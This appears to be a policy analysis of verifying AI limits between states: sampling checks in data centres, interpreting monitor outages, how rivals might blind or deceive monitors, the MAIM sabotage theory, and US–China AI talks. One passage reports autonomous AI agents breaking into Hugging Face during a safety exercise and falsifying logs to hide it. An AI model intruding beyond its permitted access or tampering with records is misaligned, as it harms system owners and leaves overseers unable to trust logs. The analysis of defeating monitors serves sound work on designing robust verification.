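The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. In a data centre with 200,000 chips, a violation that takes up 1% of the work uses as much computing as 2,000 chips running full-time, and 300 checks still have a 95% chance of exposing it.

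Disabling half the checks may only delay detection. If the violation continued and the verifier made another 150 checks the following month, its overall chance of detecting the violation would return to 95%. The verifier could also make up the missed checks later if the owner still had the data, because the taps would already have recorded the hashes. Destroying the taps would do more lasting harm, because nobody could later record the missing period.

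The 78% figure assumes that the attacker disables checks at random. If the monitored state knew in advance which half of its work would escape checking, it could put all its illicit work there with no chance of detection. The verifier should therefore choose its samples only after it has received the hashes.

Deception could be worse than disabling checks. If all 300 checks seemed to work but each had only a 50% chance of recognising illicit work, the chance of detection would again be about 78%, and the verifier would still believe it was 95%.

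A shared weakness does more damage, as it does in a submarine fleet. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that defeats every check, and otherwise finds nothing. The attacker still defeats half the checks on average, but the chance of detection falls to about 48%. This supports Cankaya's requirement that the computers in the sealed room come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible.

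### When an outage counts as evidence

Monitoring equipment also breaks down without anyone attacking it. When radiation monitoring stations stopped transmitting after the Nyonoksa explosion, outsiders could not prove whether Russia had switched them off. An AI agreement would face the same problem more often because it would depend on much more equipment.

Cankaya counts it as an outright failure if an owner cannot produce the data behind a hash, because the owner was responsible for keeping that data. If repeating the work gives a different result, or the computers in the sealed room produce conflicting results, Cankaya says the parties should investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault.

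A tap that stops sending data is harder to interpret. The formula for updating suspicion after an attack on a warning satellite applies here too. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would have a 40% chance of an outage in a given month. An outage should then raise the verifier's estimate to about 17% if an honest state would have one in 10% of months, but to about 68% if an honest state would have one in only 1% of months.

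Outside attacks make an outage weaker evidence of cheating. If outsiders also caused outages in 15% of months, whether or not the state was cheating, the 68% probability of cheating given an outage would fall to about 14%. Repeated sabotage by others would therefore give a cheating state a believable excuse.

An outage should count against the owner if tests have shown that such faults are rare, the owner controlled the equipment, and the owner refuses a prompt repair or a substitute inspection. The outage should count for less if similar equipment failed in several countries at once.

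Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before suspicion rises. If tests showed an average of two faults a year and the limit were five, an honest site would exceed it in about 1.7% of years. Across 100 honest sites, that would produce one or two false alarms a year, so exceeding the limit should start an investigation but not be treated as proof of cheating.

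Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties could presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could make the refusal a breach. An agreement could also require the owner to stop using chips whose monitors had failed until the monitors worked again. An honest owner would lose only working time, but an outsider could then shut down a data centre by breaking its monitors.

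### What already exists

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 methods of monitoring and controlling AI hardware. The methods a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips, were the least mature.

| Status in mid-2026 | Components |
|---|---|
| In use, though not for an AI treaty | Physical inspections, satellite images, power meters, customs records, whistleblower programmes, commercial network taps, confidential computing |
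| Feasible with more engineering | A chip registry, software that checks chip locations |
| Prototypes and demonstrations | Private testing of AI models, exact re-running of a small model, cryptographic proofs for modest-sized models |
| Proposed | Complete taps that neither side has to trust, sealed checking rooms, a neutral data centre, tamper-resistant meters inside chips, training runs that need several governments' approval |

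Existing components would still need a lot of work before they could verify a treaty. Cankaya notes that Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to tap and record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange, so the basic technology is mature. But the exchange did not have to protect its taps from a hostile government that controlled the building.

The cryptographic proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the private data in it. If they became practical, the verifier would not need a sealed room. Researchers have proved one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in about 13 minutes on a single chip. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could check about 11,000 requests a day at that speed. If every check were clean, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of the requests to a 200,000-chip fleet were illicit. Larger models would take more computation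 to check, and researchers have not yet made such proofs exactly reproduce the rounding errors of real AI chips.

New monitoring features inside chips would take the longest. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. A programme that began in late 2026 would finish between 2032 and 2034. Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work, although a full system for data centres would take a few years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states varied much more widely, from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

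Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to let inspectors see more than they might if they waited for better devices.

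## Whether rivals would attack each other's AI monitoring

As far as the public record shows, no two governments yet operate a system for verifying limits on AI, so there are no attacks on one to count. The case for expecting such attacks rests on an analogy with military sensors and treaty monitors, and on analysis of designs that mostly exist on paper. The analogy has four premises:

1. A rival would gain something by blinding a monitor.
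2. It could reach the monitor.
3. It would expect to escape a response that cost more than it had gained.
4. The victim would take the loss of the monitor as a sign that the rival was about to break the agreement.

A state with a motive, the means and little to fear will probably attack. The fourth premise is why the attack could be dangerous even if the attacker's aims were modest.

### What a rival would gain

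The military record is mixed. The superpowers never destroyed each other's photographic satellites, because both relied on them and wanted the treaties that satellites made possible. But Iran hit the radar in Qatar during a war in which such radars were helping to shoot down its missiles. So how much a state gains from blinding a sensor depends heavily on whether it still wants what the sensor makes possible.

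Daley describes an AI agreement that the United States and China might both want to keep. Each would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but neither would have to stop developing AI. This would suit two states that feared surprise and doubted that any lead would last. But a state that expected to turn its lead into lasting dominance would be worse off if it gave its rival warning, so it would probably refuse the agreement or, if it had already signed, have a reason to blind the monitors.

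Briefly interfering with monitoring also helps a rival more in AI than in missile building, because software changes so quickly. If monitors had a 10% chance each week of noticing a violation, they would catch a 13-week training run 75% of the time. That would fall to 41% if the rival blinded them for eight of those weeks. Losing eight weeks of monitoring during a three-year programme to build missile silos would make almost no difference. Daley adds that if monitors detect a training run only after the state has copied the finished model, they provide information but no warning. Taps that keep recording would preserve evidence from the missed weeks, but it might arrive too late.

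A state could also destroy a monitor while aiming at something else. The same cluster of chips may serve a company's customers, an intelligence agency and the armed forces. In a war, an enemy might attack the data centre to stop the military work and destroy the treaty monitors too. This would resemble the attacks on radars that both warn of nuclear missiles and help with air defence.

### Whether it could reach the monitor

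A large data centre is easy to find, unlike a missile submarine, which survives by staying hidden. The state that hosts the data centre also has daily access to any monitor inside it.

An outsider would find it harder to disable the monitoring, but not much harder if it were willing to use force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Even a drone may be enough, as the strike on the Qatari radar showed. But bombing a data centre would be hard to hide, so it would not suit an attacker that wanted to disable a monitor secretly.

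Hacking would be quieter, and AI is getting better at it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to try to cover their tracks. Australia later blamed an OpenAI agent for a break-in at a government website that holds health data.

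The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can enter a network without permission and tamper with the records investigators would need afterwards, although it was not an attack by one state on another. This is a serious problem for any monitoring system that relies on a data centre's own logs. The break-in is weaker evidence that sealed rooms and simple optical taps are vulnerable, since designers intend to keep these separate from ordinary networks.

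### What response it would expect

Reciprocity helped to protect reconnaissance satellites. In the earlier model, reciprocity works less well when the victim is less likely to notice interference and identify the attacker, or when the rivalry is less likely to continue in its present form for another year. AI could lower both probabilities. The table shows how large the gain from interfering can be, as a share of the harm from suffering interference in return, before interfering becomes the better choice.

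| Chance that the rivalry continues | Victim always identifies the attacker | Victim identifies the attacker 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% |

Identifying an attacker could be slow because an advanced AI system could imitate another country's coding style and methods, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A side that thought it was a year or two from a decisive lead might also expect the rivalry to end soon, and would then care less about later retaliation.

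The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons and will have to deal with each other for a long time, whoever leads in AI. A victim can also retaliate outside the monitoring system. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that controls such supplies can threaten to withhold them in response to an attack on its monitoring, but it would still need to identify the attacker.

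### How the victim would read the loss

The analogy is weakest on this premise. A government that loses a missile-warning satellite may fear that missiles will arrive within half an hour and destroy the forces it would use to retaliate. Losing a monitor in a data centre does not threaten those forces. The government would normally have days or weeks to decide whether to ask for a repair, demand an inspection or suspend its own compliance.

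A government would have less time if it believed that its rival's next AI system could overturn nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might do this by locating missile submarines, finding mobile launchers or producing a missile defence that stopped retaliation. The work on submarine detection by Stefanick and Sanchez gives good reasons to doubt the first of these for at least the next 20 years. Wildeford and Delaney also think that a state could probably harden its nuclear systems enough to keep a credible deterrent. But a frightened government might act even if its belief was wrong.

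Reconnaissance satellites are an exception because the ones that photograph data centres can also photograph missile bases. If China dazzled an American satellite to hide a data centre, American officials might think China was hiding missiles.

A victim could also mistake an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on this risk. If runaway AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he thought it unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

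### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals will sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not they have agreed to monitor them. They call their theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they proposed the theory.

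Hendrycks and colleagues' argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect the most dangerous route to be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. A state that did this might dominate its rivals if it kept control, and the AI could threaten everyone if it didn't. Rivals would therefore have a reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues believe rivals already have the means. A state that expected sabotage would then have less reason to attempt such a project.

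They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder. The last column adds what each step could do to treaty monitors at the same site.

| Step | Examples | Possible effect on monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading staff messages, hacking phones | Monitors still work, but the owner may fear sabotage next |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | Repeated calculations give different results, so an honest owner may look guilty |
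| Overt cyberattack | Disabling cooling or power, deleting code | Monitors may lose power |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | Monitors may be beyond repair |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening other assets | Inspections probably end |

The theory depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the chips would be difficult, adding more chips later would be harder still, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

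They don't think this balance would look after itself, and propose several measures to keep it stable:

- Each side should make clear in advance which AI projects it would attack and how, so that a limited cyberattack does not look like the start of a war.
- States should develop better cyberattacks on AI projects, so that they don't need missiles.
- Companies should build large data centres far from cities.
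- Governments should stop chip smuggling, because threats may not deter an extremist group.
- States should agree not to fortify their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the ABM Treaty, which kept both superpowers open to retaliation.
- Rivals should let each other see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights. In time, AI inspectors might examine a site and report only whether it complied.

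They also mention a joint off-switch, which would let states halt a project together. They see the standoff as temporary and hope it will give states a reason to adopt verification.

Hendrycks and colleagues want every act of sabotage to be easy to interpret, but they also value cyberattacks that leave few traces. They note that training runs fail unpredictably anyway, which makes sabotage easier to hide. If a state could pass off sabotage as an ordinary fault, the victim would not receive the warning that the escalation ladder relies on. A verifier would also have more trouble deciding whether a failed check was due to cheating, sabotage or an ordinary fault.

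### Inspections can prevent sabotage or guide it

Suppose a state thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival's data centre is running a project that could give the rival dominance. Its intelligence service would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where such a project existed and in 10% of cases where the work was harmless. After an alarm, the state's estimate should rise to about 32%, so about two alarms in three would be false. If inspections cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, an alarm would raise the estimate to about 83%.

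The state must then decide whether to attack. If the rival's success would cost it *L*, an attack would cost it *C* (including any retaliation), and the attack would work with probability *e*, then sabotage pays only if its estimate is above

*C* / (*eL*).

Inspections could also raise *e*, because they might reveal which power line or cooling plant the project relied on. Suppose they raised *e* from 40% to 80%.

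| | Estimate after an alarm | Attack costs a fifth of *L* | Attack costs a tenth of *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without inspections | 32% | Needs 50%, so it waits | Needs 25%, so it attacks |
| With inspections | 83% | Needs 25%, so it attacks | Needs 12.5%, so it attacks |

A state that greatly fears its rival's project, as in the last column, attacks after any alarm. For such a state, inspections cut the share of attacks that hit a harmless project from about two-thirds to about one-sixth. Inspections may lead a less fearful state to attack when it would otherwise have waited.

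The owner of a harmless data centre therefore has good reasons both to welcome inspectors and to keep them out. Coe and Vaynman's argument about arms control applies especially strongly here, because the inspecting state would already have announced that it might sabotage what it saw. Even limited data could help the inspecting state. Daley notes that records of chip availability and outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing is.

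Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. It might, but Iran reduced its cooperation with inspectors after the bombing of its nuclear sites in 2025. The threat also gives states a reason to hide their AI work in small sites or fortify large ones, which would make inspections harder. An agreement not to fortify would help with the large sites, but someone would have to verify it.

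### Whether rivals could see enough in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives four reasons to doubt that the United States and China could observe each other well enough for MAIM to work.

Chips and data centres are easy to count, but they may be poor measures of AI progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that had cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, which satellites cannot detect. A large chip purchase might also mean only that China was expanding its commercial cloud services.

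Progress could also be so fast that a breakthrough takes only days, and a rival might not have time to confirm it, let alone agree on a response. Each side would know this and might attack early for fear that the other was about to. Arnold's third reason is that spies will have too much to watch, because many laboratories, some with several sites, will share the work.

Spying could itself cause a crisis. An agent who gets close enough to judge a rival's progress can often steal its methods too. Both governments would probably respond with more secrecy and might spread false information to make their progress look slower.

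Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think MAIM would reduce the danger by encouraging states to talk, share information and respond gradually. They also say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, long enough for a rival to disrupt it.

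Critics sometimes blame MAIM for dangers that already exist, but Arnold also questions whether the remedy would work. A government cannot respond gradually to progress it has not noticed, and the AI inspectors that might help do not yet exist. His argument is less persuasive for very large projects, which would still need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, although a rival would have to find out what those chips were doing.

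### Red lines and empty threats

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its victim usually knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's forces would very likely survive to retaliate successfully. AI progress, by contrast, comes in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Sabotage might also fail, since a company can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

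Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM relies on sabotaging a dangerous project before it succeeds, not on retaliation. The threat would therefore not depend on having forces that could survive an attack or on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. This is a fair correction, but it makes MAIM a less reassuring model for protecting monitors, because a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival's project succeeds. Under nuclear deterrence, each side has a reason to wait because it can still retaliate later.

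Hendrycks and Khoja propose treating an intelligence recursion as a red line. They think rivals would clearly be justified in intervening if a huge number of AI systems were designing the next generation without human help. They add that a threat does not need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

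A crippled power grid is easy to recognise, but the full automation of a laboratory's research might not be. A laboratory could hand more and more of its research to AI over several years, and outsiders might see no change when it handed over the last of it. Chips running automated researchers might look much like chips used to answer customers' questions. Without inspections, rivals would have to rely on spies or the laboratory's own disclosures to learn whether it had crossed the red line.

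RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They point out that a state that gives up its project suffers essentially the same loss as one whose project a rival sabotages, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed.

Sabotage that usually works may still not deter a state from racing. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time and the state loses only its project. The state then has a 10% chance of winning the race if it continues and no chance if it stops. To make stopping the better choice, sabotage would have to impose a further loss worth more than a ninth of the value of winning. Bombing a data centre might do that, but quietly spoiling a training run probably would not, so the threats most likely to deter are also the most likely to start a war.

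Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government would carry out those threats. China might prefer some risk of American domination to a serious risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But China did not test a bomb until 1964 and Iran did not have one, so neither could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons.

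In reply to the RAND argument, Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage would be useful even if it failed to deter. A state that insisted on racing would have to spend money on protection, and might avoid the riskiest methods if those were the most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would have "ample confirmation" of its hostile intentions.

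That last claim is the least convincing part of the reply, because a state may fortify its data centres either to dominate its rivals or because they have threatened to sabotage the centres. American officials similarly misread Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors, and states could easily make a similar mistake about AI.

### Making sabotage less useful

Other RAND work takes the opposite approach of making a state's own AI sector harder to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It proposes that the United States deter conflict over AI by making its companies, data centres and other AI infrastructure more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

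Resilience lowers the reward for attacking. If a country does all its advanced AI work at one site, an attack with an 80% chance of disabling that site has the same chance of stopping the work. If the country can continue at any of five sites, the attacker must disable all five, and the chance of stopping the work falls to about 33%, assuming the attacks are independent.

Whether this would calm a rival depends on what the surviving AI could do. Submarines reassure their owner without giving it a way to disarm an enemy. A superintelligent AI that survived sabotage might reassure its owner and also let it disarm an enemy, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues treat fortified data centres more like missile defences. If AI gives only a modest military advantage, the RAND approach looks better, because the rival has less to fear from an AI project it can't stop.

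Some forms of resilience complicate verification more than others. Spreading work over many small sites makes each harder to attack, but it gives inspectors more places to check. Spare cooling equipment, backup power and copies of important records would also reduce the damage from sabotage, without hiding anything from inspectors.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher alternative, in which the United States could harden its data centres, threaten massive retaliation and make its AI progress hard to observe. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination between rivals. It would work against monitoring, since each side would be trying to hide its progress from the other.

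### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but the published accounts do not mention monitoring each other's data centres or protecting monitors from interference. Trump and Xi announced a regular dialogue after their summit in Washington in September 2026. The White House said the next meeting would take place by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

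*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to AI. In otherwise similar terms, both governments say they will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had led the first talks earlier that month, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, which dates the next round to 27 November. Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and discuss keeping human judgement in command.

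Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, reports more detailed Chinese aims in *What the November China–US AI Dialogue Will Discuss* (title translated). It says the two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, and should decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report.

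EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or explain what would follow an alert. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents.

An incident channel could still help if a monitor failed or an AI agent accidentally broke into a foreign network, because the government responsible could quickly explain what had happened. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident, so the explanation alone should do little to change the other side's estimate of whether it was deliberate. The victim would need evidence that a guilty government would find hard to produce, such as immediate access to the system that caused the damage. Logs would not be enough, because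 they can be falsified, as they were in the Hugging Face case.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed, at their meeting in Shenzhen in November, that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, since inspectors would have to see inside a military command system to know whether a person had made the decision.

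Trump opposed global rules for AI at the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

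The Chinese proposal on reporting could nevertheless bring monitoring into the talks. If the two governments agreed on consequences for failing to report an incident, each would want a way to detect incidents the other had not reported.
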